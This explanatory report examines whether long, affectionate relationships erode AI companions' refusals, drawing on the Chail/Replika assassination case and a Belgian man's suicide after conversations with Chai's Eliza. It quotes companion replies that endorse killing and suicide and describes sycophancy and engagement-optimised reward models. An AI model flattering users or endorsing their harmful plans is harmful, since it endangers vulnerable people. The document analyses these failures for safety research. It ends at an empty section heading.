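# AI companions that endorse a user's harmful plans after a long, affirming relationship

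## How a companion app produces a reply, and where a refusal comes from

An AI companion is a chatbot that plays a continuing friend, partner or character for one user. It can run in a dedicated app such as Replika, Character.AI or Chai, or in a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini. On 17 December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, told his Replika companion, Sarai, that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) quotes his message. Sarai replied, "That's very wise," according to LBC's *Star Wars fanatic with AI girlfriend given nine-year sentence*.

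Would the same model have objected if that message had been the first one he sent? Later cases, several of them suicides, raise the same question about other companions. One answer is that affection and shared fantasy gradually stopped the model from objecting when it otherwise would have, and that training a model to refuse therefore does not protect users in long relationships. Judging that answer requires some knowledge of how an app produces a reply.

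### What the model receives

A companion's replies come from a language model, a program that takes in a text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model normally carries nothing over from one reply to the next. Each time the user writes, the app puts together a new text and the model continues that. Xoul.AI, a role-play app, describes the procedure in its user guide, *Memory & Context*: the app compiles the text from every feature in use into one document, the prompt, and the model generates what comes next. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the character chatbots that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and their input has much the same shape. A typical prompt contains:

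1. The developer's instructions, often called the system prompt.
2. The character description. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, built theirs from three fields: a name, a description of who the character is and how it is related to the user, and a personality, meaning temperament and way of speaking.
3. Stored memories, which are notes that stay available after the original messages have gone. On Xoul.AI the user fills in a memories field. ChatGPT's memory is more automatic: according to a help page from OpenAI, it can draw on past chats, saved memories and custom instructions, and ChatGPT selects what is relevant to a reply.
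4. The most recent messages from both sides, as many as fit.
5. The user's new message, after which the text breaks off where the character's answer is due.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text for each reply, called its context window. Xoul.AI caps the prompt at about 12,000 tokens (a token is roughly four characters) for free users and 32,000 for subscribers on its Gold plan. The character description and other standing texts use some of that space, and the rest holds, by the guide's estimate, between 8 and 50 messages for a free user and between 45 and 185 on the Gold plan. If a free user who writes long messages and gets long replies mentions in the morning that he has stopped taking his medication, that sentence is no longer in the prompt twenty messages later. The model cannot use it in a reply unless he has also saved it as a memory.

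Some context windows are much smaller. Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, an undated guide for people who build models for the Chai app, gives a default of 512 tokens, or around 2,000 characters. The character's persona always stays in and may take up to half of that space, while the creator's sample dialogue shrinks as the real conversation grows. With those settings, the model would receive less than a page of text from a relationship of several months.

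A "long relationship" can mean the one the user remembers or the one the model receives. The user may remember half a year of affection when the model receives only the last afternoon of it. The reply depends on the affirming history, meaning the earlier messages and stored memories in which user and companion have expressed affection and agreement, but only on the part of it that reaches the prompt. Intimacy can also be present with no history at all, because the character description can make the companion a devoted wife of ten years from the first message.

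### Fixed weights, changing text

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model continues a text. If θ stands for the weights and x for the assembled prompt, the app draws the reply y from a probability distribution:

y ~ π_θ(y | x)

The model's weights θ normally stay fixed during a conversation, from the first message to the thousandth, so the relationship can affect a reply only through the prompt x. Two people who sent identical prompts to the same model would have the same chance of getting any given reply, however differently they felt about the model.

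This makes the question about Chail testable in principle. In a history-swap test, a researcher keeps the final message the same, puts different histories in front of it, and compares the replies. The app draws each reply at random from a distribution, so one reply per history would prove little, and the researcher has to run each version many times.

A relationship acts only through the prompt, with two exceptions. The first is ranking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Chai Research in which the chatbot drafts several replies, a reward model scores them, and the app sends the one with the highest score. The reward model estimates how likely a user is to find a reply engaging, given the conversation so far. It was trained on whether users wrote back, whether they asked for a different version,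 and how many stars they gave. The chatbot's weights do not change, but other people's past reactions help determine which draft is sent. Because the score measures engagement, if one draft objects to a plan and another plays along, the higher score would go to whichever kind had kept people writing.

Retraining is the other exception, and it does change the model's weights. Meta trained 15 successive versions of its character models, using data that included conversations with real users. Nie and colleagues settled on two user signals for selecting training examples, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They also limited any one character to 3% of the sampled conversations. Replika says in an undated post about safety that it uses upvotes and downvotes to fine-tune its model. It concedes that people upvote replies that agree with them, so the model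 may start to agree too much.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it should not. For example, a man writes that his sister must hate him because she forgot his birthday, and the companion replies that she clearly does.

Retraining combines data from many users, so a single relationship probably changes the weights very little, and only at the next release. But retraining can make every companion on an app more agreeable, on the first message as much as on the thousandth. In that case, a history-swap test would show no difference even though the app had become worse.

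### Where an objection can come from

In this report, a refusal is a reply that declines to help with or approve a harmful act. A companion can refuse warmly, for example by telling a user who writes that she means to end her life tonight that it cares about her, will not go along with this and wants her to call a crisis line now. An endorsement is a reply that approves, encourages or invites a harmful act that the user has said they intend.

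At least four parts of the system can produce a refusal, and a shared history bears on each of them differently.

**Safety training.** Before any fine-tuning, a language model only continues text in whatever direction the text seems to be going. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes two later stages that shape how it answers people. In instruction fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce example answers token by token. In preference training, they compare whole answers and train the model towards the better one and away from the worse. Developers use both stages for safety by including examples in which the good answer is a refusal. Replika used only a few hundred rows of sample answers to teach its model, among other things, not to condone violence. Ordinary safety training means fine-tuning of this general sort, mostly on single messages and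 short conversations.

Developers tune companions against objecting too much as well as too little. Meta's annotators marked "false refusals", in which the model turned down a normal request, and the company tracked how often its characters sounded preachy. Those are reasonable things to fix, since a companion that lectures is unpleasant to talk to.

A developer can write a rule against harm into the prompt. A sample template in *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, a Chinese translation of an engineering post by Character.AI, gives the character a name and adds that it is "meant to be helpful and never harmful to humans". The template is demonstration code, so it does not show what instructions the company's live characters received.

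An instruction in the prompt works only if the model has learned to give it priority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command, which sets the order of precedence among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. Under an earlier version, the model had to obey developers and users except in certain categories, where it had to refuse or give a limited, safe answer. OpenAI (2025) listed self-harm instructions and advice that helps with a violent act as examples of harm. The company has since revised the spec, including in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, including harm minimisation. The updated spec also has a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's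 understanding of what people intend, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

If a model follows that last piece of guidance, a shared history should sometimes make it more likely to object. For example, if a user wrote on Monday about wanting to die, an ambiguous sentence on Friday has a fairly plain meaning. A model that received only Friday's sentence would have less reason to object.

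Many apps run a separate filter beside the main model. This is often a classifier, a smaller program that sorts messages into categories. Replika's sorts everything the user and the companion write into safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm. When it detects self-harm, the app replaces the generated text with one of a set of prepared answers. Meta's system automatically rejects unsafe prompts and unsafe replies. A filter that checks one message at a time has the major advantage that a long, affectionate history doesn't affect its result, but it can miss a plan whose meaning depends on earlier messages. Other filters use more context, such as the one that Liao and colleagues built, which checks the latest reply together with the preceding dialogue.

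*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as playing characters by predicting what each character might say. According to the paper, the helpful, harmless assistant is one such character, which later training makes the default, and a model can move away from it during a conversation (persona drift). A companion app asks the model to play a different character from the start. A model playing a sensible older sister may object to a harmful plan simply because that character would, while a model playing an assassin's loyal accomplice would probably encourage it.

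In role-play, the user and the model write as characters in a situation that both treat as a story. If a user playing a pirate captain announces that he will burn the fort at dawn, and the companion, as first mate, fetches the torches, neither has endorsed arson. The reply becomes dangerous when the captain's line expresses something the user intends to carry out.

A model playing a character can still refuse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which developers fine-tuned the same small model into several personalities and asked each where to buy steroids. All of them declined, each in its own manner. The same passage cautions that this kind of training can instil any trait, good or bad.

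An endorsement reaches the user only if none of these four safeguards stops it. The transcript seldom shows which of them the app had or which one failed. A bad reply after months of affection is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the affection undid the model's training.

### The argument in four premises

The case for saying that long relationships defeat safety training can be set out as follows.

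1. The companion endorsed the user's harmful plan.
2. It would have objected to the same plan without the shared history.
3. Intimacy and role-play made the difference.
4. Ordinary safety training works only on short exchanges.

Conclusion: ordinary safety training cannot survive a long, affirming history.

Each premise can be false on its own. The first depends on what the companion was replying to. If the user's message was ambiguous, a warm reply may approve of something other than the harmful act. A companion can also encourage one part of a plan while objecting to another.

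The second premise is about something that did not happen, so a transcript cannot confirm it. If the model had little safety training, it might have approved the plan on the first day. In that case, no willingness to refuse was lost during the relationship, and there is no change for the third premise to explain.

Even if the conversation history contributed to the app's endorsement of the plan, something other than intimacy or role-play may have been responsible. There are other possible explanations, and each could apply without a close relationship. A long conversation leaves the developer's instructions as a smaller fraction of the prompt. It may also repeat the plan so often that the plan reads as settled. On apps with a button for regenerating a reply, the user may have kept pressing it until an agreeable version came up.

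The fourth premise is about training in general, so no single case can establish it. Replika's post gives it some support. The company found that its safety fine-tuning worked "reasonably well in short contexts" and said it was no cure-all, but this was one company using a few hundred examples. Meta's engineers, aiming mainly for engagement, optimised the last reply in conversations that already had a history, and there is no obvious reason a developer couldn't train refusals the same way. The premise may therefore have more to do with how developers usually train their models than with any limit of the method.

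Even if all four claims are true, they would show only that a certain kind of training failed in certain models after certain histories. To support "cannot survive", the argument also needs a reason to think that training on long, affectionate conversations would fail. The conclusion also covers only what training puts into the weights. An app whose model has stopped objecting may still have a filter that catches the message.

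## What counts as endorsing a plan: Jaswant Singh Chail and Replika

Chail pleaded guilty in February 2023 to three offences, one of them under the Treason Act 1842, so there was no jury trial. The judge still had to decide how ill Chail had been when he committed them, and heard six days of psychiatric evidence, some of it about the messages between Chail and Sarai. The judge's sentencing remarks also give dates for events that news reports tend to merge.

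### The sequence of events

Chail told a psychiatrist that he formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar, where British troops killed hundreds of people. Between February and April he applied unsuccessfully to the Royal Marines, the Royal Navy, the Army and the Ministry of Defence Police. Hilliard was sure that some of these applications were attempts to get close to the royal family. In September Chail searched online for "Sandringham Christmas" (Sandringham is a royal residence). He looked for a firearm, and on 9 November he ordered a crossbow.

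Chail joined Replika on 2 December, just over three weeks after ordering the weapon, and created Sarai. The dates and paraphrased replies below come from Hilliard, and most of the quoted replies come from reporters who covered the hearings.

- 5 December: Chail wrote that he was an assassin. He asked whether Sarai still loved him and still thought him a good person. To "I'm an assassin" the reply was "I'm impressed", and to the question about love it was "Absolutely I do", according to Duncan (2023), in *AI chat bot 'encouraged' Star Wars fan's plot to kill queen*. Sarai also called him "very good", as Business Insider India's *The man who broke into Windsor Castle to assassinate the late Queen* (2023) reported.
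- 9 December: Sarai asked how he felt about role-play and suggested a romantic one.
- 11 December: Chail mentioned a preparation he was making. Sarai asked what would happen once he had achieved his purpose, and he answered that he would probably die. Sarai replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live.
- 13 December: He asked whether Sarai thought he was mad, delusional, insecure or all three. It did not think so.
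- 17 December: He wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and Sarai called this very wise. A nod, written between asterisks, preceded the words, as a screenshot in the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* shows. He asked whether he would be able to do it. "Yes, you will," Sarai replied, according to LBC. The NZ Herald adds an exchange about whether he could still manage it if the Queen was at Windsor and not at Sandringham, to which the answer was "We have to find a way."
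- 18 December: He suggested that Sarai loved him only because of its programming. Sarai answered that it was a robot "through and through". The next day it told him that their love was real.
- 22 December: He asked for advice about going after his target earlier than planned. Sarai reassured him that this would be all right.
- 24 December: He told Sarai that he would die the next day. Sarai replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

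Shortly after eight the next morning, a protection officer found Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with the loaded crossbow. He said he was there to kill the Queen. He dropped the weapon when the officer told him to and was taken into custody, and nobody was hurt.

### Whether a program can endorse anything

There is no reason to think that Replika's software wanted the Queen dead. If endorsing a plan means wanting it to succeed, then perhaps no companion has ever endorsed one. In that case, the argument about long relationships fails at its first premise, that companions endorse harmful plans, whatever the transcripts contain.

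Criminal law has a similar difficulty. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has considered companies that let an AI system write to investors without an employee checking its messages. Offences that require knowledge or intent are hard to apply there, according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, highlighted Chail's case in an annual report. He warned of the legal difficulties of "pinning liability on machines and their creators", according to the John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI*. These problems concern whom to hold responsible, and they need not be resolved before examining what the words on the screen conveyed to the user.

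*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025), by the University of Exeter philosopher Lucy Osler, starts from distributed cognition, the theory that a person's thinking can run partly through tools and other people. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook as part of his memory. Chail could have recorded his plan in a notebook, but Sarai, his Replika chatbot, also told him that it still loved him. Osler argues that Sarai was both a tool for thinking the plan through and a "quasi-Other", something a user treats as a conversation partner whether or not he believes it is a person. Approval from such a partner can feel like social confirmation. Osler adds that the written log may have looked to Chail like proof that someone else shared his beliefs.

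The test should be what a reply conveys, but the particular user's interpretation is a poor measure of that, because a user may hear things that aren't there. On 14 December, Chail told Sarai that he had turned on his car radio, tuned to static, and heard voices come through. If his interpretation were the standard, even static would count as endorsing an assassination whenever he heard approval in it.

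A better standard is that a reply endorses a plan if an ordinary reader who has seen the conversation so far would take it as approving, encouraging or inviting the act. Applying this standard doesn't require a theory of what goes on inside the model.

A flatterer who calls a plan wise has still approved of it, and I think the same is true of a chatbot that calls one "very wise". Someone could object that ordinary readers know companions agree with nearly everything, so the phrase conveys next to nothing. Chail himself had this thought on 18 December, when he wondered whether the love was only programming. I think the objection confuses how much a person should trust praise with whether it is praise.

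### Five kinds of reply

Replies that people loosely call encouragement can do at least five things. They can express affection for the user. They can fail to object, by ignoring the harmful act and talking about something else. They can agree with a belief that supports the plan, such as the user's idea of who he is. They can encourage him to act, by approving of the act, urging it or telling him he will succeed when he hesitates. They can give practical help, meaning information or planning that makes the act easier to carry out.

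Affection alone is not endorsement. "Absolutely I do" answered a question about love, and a parent might say the same to a son who had confessed to something terrible. But a parent would probably also ask him not to hurt anyone, and the reply as reported does not. The reply therefore also counts as a failure to object.

Failing to object is not endorsement either, though it can be dangerous. Chail wrote in his journal that he had told a horse in a field who he was and what he was planning, but nobody would take the horse's silence as approval. Silence means more from a partner that can answer, especially when the user has asked directly what it thinks. Even then, an ordinary reader can tell the difference between a companion that changes the subject and one that calls the plan wise.

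Agreement with a belief is harder to classify, because it depends on the belief. "I'm impressed" came after Chail had called himself an assassin, but 12 days before the message in which he named the Queen. He also called himself a Sith, one of the villains of *Star Wars*, and a reader who knew only that much might have taken the exchange for a game. The reply expressed admiration for an identity rather than approval of a plan, since he had not set one out in the reported messages. The answer of 13 December, that he was not mad or delusional, is more worrying because it countered a doubt Chail had raised about his own mind, though it contained nothing in favour of killing anyone.

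When Sarai replied "That's very wise", it was agreeing with a belief Chail had stated about his purpose. But agreeing that a man's purpose is to kill someone means agreeing that he should do it. An ordinary reader would take the reply as approval of the killing, and "Yes, you will" as encouragement to go through with it. Sarai therefore endorsed the plan on 17 December, so the first premise of the argument holds in Chail's case.

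Sarai's replies encouraged Chail but gave him little practical help. "We have to find a way" makes Sarai a partner in the plan but offers no method. The reply of 22 December comes closer to practical help, because Chail had asked for advice about timing and the answer settled a question of planning. But it gave him no information he lacked, and is better classed as encouragement. The closest thing to information is in Chail's journal, where he wrote that Sarai had said his target would be at a castle. Hilliard does not find that this decided where Chail went. Osler writes that Sarai appears to have helped Chail refine the details of his plan, which is more than these replies support.

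Sarai's reply of 24 December is the hardest to classify. Chail planned to kill the Queen and expected her guards to kill him, but Sarai responded only to the prospect of his own death. It first said it would never let him die, which is an objection, though an empty one because an app could not stop him. It then accepted the idea of a reunion after death, which made dying attractive to him. Chail later told one of his psychiatrists that being united with Sarai in the afterlife had been quite a big motive.

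It is more accurate to grade each part of the reply against each act than to call the whole reply neutral, because a user can keep the promise and disregard the protest. Sarai objects to Chail's death but also agrees with a belief that rewards it. The reply contains neither approval of nor objection to killing the Queen, which Sarai had approved of a week earlier. A reader would probably conclude that the companion was sad about the plan and had accepted it. Hilliard paraphrases this exchange rather than quoting it, so the exact wording could shift that judgement somewhat.

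The same division explains why Sarai told Chail on 11 December that his purpose was to live, but on 17 December approved of a plan he expected to die carrying out. The first reply was about his dying and the second about his killing someone. On Christmas Eve Sarai still objected to his dying, and it did not object to the killing in any reported reply, so these messages do not show it dropping an earlier objection.

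### How long the relationship was

Chail had been on Replika for 23 days, though accounts of the case often describe a long relationship. LBC wrote of a relationship formed "in the months leading up to" the attempt, and a Metropolitan Police commander told the station that Chail had talked to the chatbot a good deal in the last couple of months.

Chail and Sarai exchanged 5,280 messages, according to The Guardian's *AI chatbot 'encouraged' man who planned to kill queen, court told* (2023). That is about 230 a day. DailyAI's *Man who plotted to kill the Queen was conversing with an AI* puts the total above 6,000. The BBC reports that they chatted almost every night between 8 and 22 December, and many of the messages were sexually explicit.

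Chail may have believed that his relationship with Sarai began long before he used the app. He told doctors that he had heard a female voice since childhood, and after his arrest he said that the voice and the app were the same person. DailyAI quotes his message to Sarai, "I loved you long before you loved me." That earlier history could have reached the prompt only if he typed it in.

By Hilliard's dating, the admiring reply to "I'm an assassin" came three days after Chail joined Replika and four days before Sarai suggested role-play, so a long history cannot explain it. The approval of 17 December, however, came after two weeks of affection, and its nod, written between asterisks, is in the style of role-play, so the second premise could still hold for that reply.

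### What the psychiatrists disputed

Three psychiatrists gave evidence. Christian Brown and Jonathan Hafferty had both been in charge of Chail's treatment at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. Nigel Blackwood, whom the prosecution instructed, had interviewed Chail for four hours.

Brown and Hafferty concluded that Chail was autistic and had been psychotic, meaning out of contact with reality, at the time of the offences. Blackwood disagreed on both points. He described a lonely, frustrated and naive 19-year-old who wanted a purpose and some notoriety. All three saw signs of depression but differed over how severe it was.

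Much of the dispute was about what Chail thought Sarai was. He gave inconsistent accounts of the figures he saw and heard. He told Blackwood that he had never truly believed in them, and Blackwood took the message about programming as a sign that Chail could still tell software from a person. Blackwood did not think the chats suggested psychosis. BreakingNews.ie's *Stars Wars fan who aimed to kill late queen exchanged sex talk* quotes him telling the court, "None of this speaks to me about a loss of contact with reality." Brown thought that Chail had used the chatbot as "a conduit to a spiritual Sarai", a phrase from his evidence quoted in Booth (2023), *Moment police stop crossbow attacker who claimed he was told to kill*. The prosecutor suggested that Chail had known all along that Sarai was an AI and had been testing what it could do. According to The Independent, Hafferty did not accept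 that calling a chatbot an angel was normal, rational behaviour.

The disagreement affects how dangerous the replies were. If Blackwood was right, "united in death" was a line in a fantasy that Chail controlled and could stop. If Brown and Hafferty were right, he read it as a promise from a being who could keep it. The reply is classified the same way in either case, because an ordinary reader sees the same words.

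Brown and Blackwood held opposite views of Chail's illness but were closer on the chatbot's influence. Brown said that Chail, who was lonely, depressed and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given him. Blackwood wrote that its supportive programming may have served to "bolster and reinforce" his intentions. Business Insider India reported that he was firmer in court, where he said the AI's responses had reassured and reinforced Chail in his planning. Their agreement carries some weight given their different diagnoses, but it is still clinical judgement about one person, and there is no way to observe what he would have done without the chatbot.

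Hilliard mostly sided with the treating doctors. He found it reasonable to conclude that Chail was autistic, and accepted that by 25 December Chail was psychotic and had a delusional belief that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot. Hilliard could not say exactly when the psychosis began, but thought it was September at the earliest. He also found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill, and that his psychosis then came to involve his existing preoccupations. Hilliard therefore concluded that Chail's responsibility was "still significant".

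Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, beginning in hospital, with a further five years on licence. He reduced the terms for Chail's mental disorder, his guilty pleas, and matters such as his age and remorse. He made no separate reduction for anything the chatbot had written and did not find that it had caused the offences.

### Whether reinforcement is causation

Replika did not give Chail the idea for the plot. By the time he got the app, he had had the idea for months and had already ordered the weapon. Brown and Hafferty thought he was already psychotic during his autumn preparations, so in their view Replika did not start the illness either. The police commander told LBC that the intentions, the plans and the violence were Chail's own.

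The chatbot may still have contributed, because someone with a plan and a crossbow might never use them. Reinforcement strengthens an existing intention, and it is a cause of the act if the person would otherwise have wavered, waited or given up. Chail asked whether he was mad, whether he could do it and whether he could go early. These are the sort of questions a wavering person asks, and each answer removed a reason to stop.

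Osler makes a stronger suggestion, which she labels speculative, that Sarai's confirmation helped turn Chail's private belief into something that felt shared and therefore real enough to act on. Psychiatrists have long noticed that people with delusions seldom act on them. A patient who believes that he is a general does not usually try to command an army, but Chail did act. However, he had applied to the armed forces, searched for a gun and ordered a crossbow in pursuit of the plan before he met Sarai, which counts against the idea that Sarai first moved him to act. Sarai might have affected only the last stage, from preparing to travelling to Windsor, and the evidence is consistent with that but does not establish it.

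"Without the chatbot" can mean that Chail never downloaded Replika, or that he did and Sarai's replies opposed the killing as plainly as they opposed his death. In the first case, he would have received no encouragement from the app, but he also would not have read that his purpose was to live. The second case is the relevant comparison for judging the replies, and it makes the app look worse, because an objection from Sarai might have influenced him. Chail wrote that he had lied to nearly everyone except Sarai, so hardly anyone else was in a position to argue with him.

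There is some evidence that Chail listened. In a police interview in February 2022, he said he had been hiding in the castle grounds, in what he saw as the perfect position, when he began to think about what he was doing. He remembered being told "earlier in the month" that his purpose was to live. He said he decided he was not a killer and walked out towards the officer.

This account is self-serving, and Chail gave it while facing prosecution and before starting antipsychotic medication. Minutes before he gave himself up, he had sent his family and friends the video announcing the assassination, with a message that his death was near. But the messages of 11 December do contain the reply he described, and Hilliard, who said he had treated Chail's accounts with caution, accepted that Chail had abandoned the plan because he remembered that reply. Chail remembered it two weeks later, when it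 may well have dropped out of the text that the model received.

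## Refusals lost and refusals never there: the Belgian man and Chai's Eliza

Sarai called the assassination plan wise after two weeks of affectionate messages, but nobody knows how it would have replied to the same message on the first day. One possibility is erosion, in which a model that would object to a plan at the start of a conversation stops objecting because of what it and the user have written since. The other is absent refusal, in which the model would not have objected even in a new conversation.

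The same transcript can fit both explanations, because a user may not mention a plan until late in the relationship. Suppose a woman chats happily with a companion for a month, then writes that she means to end her life, and it encourages her. Because the log contains only one reply to such a plan, we can't tell from it whether the model lost its refusals during the month or never had any.

### The new-conversation test

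Testers can distinguish eroded refusals from absent ones by putting the plan to the same system in many new conversations and comparing how often it objects there with how often it objects after the history in question. Erosion requires the system to object much more often in new conversations. If it almost never objects even in those, the refusal was absent from the start. A system can also show some of both. A model that objects in 40 of 100 new conversations and in 10 of 100 after a long history has become less likely to object, but most users would have received no objection even on the first day.

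A harmful reply in a new conversation is strong evidence against erosion, because it needed no history. An objection in a new conversation is less conclusive, since it shows only that the model had a refusal that a long history could have eroded. A model that objects nine times in ten still fails one time in ten by chance, and the user in the news may have received one of those failures. To establish erosion, a researcher also has to measure pₕ, which requires a history-swap test.

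"The same system" has to include the character description, the method of choosing replies and any filters, as well as the weights. The tester also has to state the plan plainly. If a user has spent weeks calling death "the journey", then "I leave tonight" sounds harmless in a new conversation, and a cheerful answer doesn't show whether the model would refuse to endorse the plan if it were stated plainly.

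### Six weeks with Eliza

In early 2023 a Belgian man in his thirties killed himself after six weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot on the Chai app. The main account is La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be* (2023), which calls him Pierre and his widow Claire. Pierre was a health researcher with two young children. About two years before his death he became anxious about the climate, and he set aside his doctoral thesis, read about it obsessively and withdrew from his family. He came to believe that no human solution was left, put his hopes in technology and AI, and grew very religious. A year before his death, Claire pressed him to go to a hospital emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him or prescribe anything.

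As with Chail, Pierre's trouble began before he used the app. Eliza, the chatbot, became his confidante. According to La Libre, it almost always went along with his reasoning and never contradicted him. When he worried about what would become of his wife and children, it replied that they were dead. It told him, "I feel that you love me more than her," and later, "We will live together, as one person, in paradise." Claire said that the conversations turned mystical and that Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would take care of the planet and save humanity through AI.

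Some retellings, including The Markup's *In AI We (Don't) Trust*, present the "paradise" line as Eliza's answer to the man's suicidal thoughts. Taken alone, the line could be read as romantic, and La Libre places it after an exchange about love. La Libre prints no reply to his offer of sacrifice. De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) says the chatbot seemed to encourage the offer, while Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* says only that the chatbot did not try to dissuade him.

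The last exchange is much harder to excuse. Eliza asked Pierre why, if he wanted to die, he had not done it sooner. A few lines later it asked, "But you still want to join me?" He said he did. In that context, an ordinary reader would take the second question as an invitation to die, so the companion endorsed the plan.

Few people have read the messages that could show whether Eliza would have objected six weeks earlier. Pierre had saved the conversations on his computer and phone. Claire and her relatives found them after his death and gave La Libre access. The public has 13 lines from the final exchange and a handful of shorter quotations. Their English wording is approximate because the version of La Libre's article in *Incident 505*, the AI Incident Database's collection of press reports on the case, is labeled as AI-translated.

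Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI expert who put the family in touch with the newspaper, called the first exchanges fairly standard in an interview with Lovens (2023), *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*. She said that the chatbot should have stopped or warned Pierre as soon as the word suicide came up, but that the exchange carried on "as if nothing had happened". If she was describing the first time he mentioned suicide, Eliza did not refuse even then. She did not say how far into the six weeks this was, so Eliza might have refused at the start and become less likely to do so before he raised the subject.

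### Opening the app afresh

Journalists at De Standaard ran something close to the new-conversation test. They made a new companion on Chai, named it Shirley and posed as a depressed person. Shirley tried to cheer the tester up a few times. Moments later it suggested killing someone, then suggested the tester as an even better choice. When the tester asked whether it meant this, it answered, "If you want to die, go ahead." The app showed no warning or helpline.

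Reporters at Motherboard, Vice's technology section, tried the app after the death became news. Chai had added a crisis message by then, but Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) reports that the app gave them information about suicide methods "with very little prompting" when they asked outright for help to die.

Both results suggest that the refusal was never there, since neither tester had spent six weeks being affectionate with the companion. Shirley's attempts at comfort complicate this a little, because the model could evidently produce a kind reply, yet it produced a harmful one within minutes. That could be erosion on a very small scale, or chance. Either way, the harmful reply did not depend on a long relationship.

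The tests have limits. Neither newsroom reported how many times it tried, so the tests can't be used to estimate p₀. Motherboard's reporters asked for practical help, which differs from Pierre's offer to die for the planet. They also found that Chai had a default bot called Eliza and several user-made Elizas with different personalities, and La Libre's account does not establish which one Pierre used. Some of the app's characters were designed to be intimate from the start, such as one called "possessive girlfriend". If Pierre's Eliza had a description like that, its jealousy of Claire may have had little to do with its weeks of conversation with Pierre.

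The journalists also tested the app after Pierre's death, and the model may have changed in between. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) lists a major update in March 2023, the month the story broke, and describes frequent retraining on recent conversations. De Standaard tested the app before Chai added its warning, but this could have been before or after the March update. In principle, Pierre's version might have objected where the later one did not. That would mean the model became less safe just as Chai was trying to make the app safer, which is possible for a company that retrains on its users' chats but is not the most likely explanation.

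### What Chai had trained its model to do

La Libre's article described Eliza as using ChatGPT technology, and other early reports also credited OpenAI. The Brussels Times corrected this on 29 March 2023. Eliza ran on GPT-J, an open-source language model with six billion parameters from the group EleutherAI. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse some requests, and a long conversation might erode those refusals. But GPT-J was a general text-continuation model, so any refusals Eliza had would have come mainly from Chai.

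Chai first fine-tuned GPT-J on novels and other literature because, as Irvine and colleagues explain, ordinary conversational text had made the chatbot bland, whereas fiction made it captivating. De Ketelaere suspected that people were amusing themselves by putting words into Eliza's mouth, partly because replies such as "Oh, God no…" sounded too human. Training on fiction is a simpler explanation for that style. It may also explain some of the content, because characters in novels don't usually suggest getting help when a lover says he is ready to die for them.

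Chai then added the reward model that chooses between drafts. In its most successful version, a reply r counted as engaging (y = 1) if the user sent at least two more messages afterwards and did not ask for a different reply. Otherwise it counted as unengaging (y = 0). The reward model learned to estimate

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, recent dialogue)

for each draft, usually four of them. The researchers trained the reward model on data from a collection of 50 million partial conversations.

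They tested the method on live users, comparing groups who had the reward model with groups who did not. Conversation length means the average number of messages a user sends in a session, and it rose by up to 70%. Thirty-day retention is the share of users who are active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. A month-long trial compared three versions of the reward model, with these changes relative to the same chatbot without one:

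| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

None of these measures records whether a reply was good for the person. If a reply persuades a suicidal man to put down his phone and wake his wife, the conversation ends, so the reply counts as unengaging and the reward model learns to score similar replies lower. A reply that keeps him talking about paradise counts as a success. The effect on any single reply may be small, but it favors the more harmful reply in the conversations where harm matters most.

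Six of Eliza's seven lines in the final exchange were questions, as one might expect from a system that rewards replies for getting an answer. The evidence for this link is thin, because the paper doesn't report whether the reward model favoured questions, and it is not public whether Pierre's version of the app used a reward model. Even if it did, the long relationship would have had little influence on which draft was chosen. In the researchers' tests, the reward model did best when it read only the last 256 tokens, roughly 1,000 characters, and reading twice as much brought no improvement.

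Chai also trained for safety. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, gave new users different versions of the chatbot and compared retention after 30 days. Users can rewrite a companion's replies, and the researchers trained one version on all these edits and another only on edits that passed a safety filter. An automatic classifier gave the filtered version a safety score of 70.2% and the unfiltered one 45.7%. But the unfiltered version kept more users, with retention 27.6% above the baseline, compared with 20.6% for the filtered one. Adding a moderation layer to the unfiltered version raised its safety score to 62.2% and its retention gain to 34.5%, the highest of any version.

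That last result is encouraging because it suggests that a company can make its model safer and still keep its users. However, the filter's listed categories cover hate, sexual content and violence but not self-harm, so a model could pass as safe without anyone having trained it to object to a suicide. The paper came out in April 2023, after Pierre's death, and the version he used may have had less safety training than the ones the paper describes.

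### Chai's response

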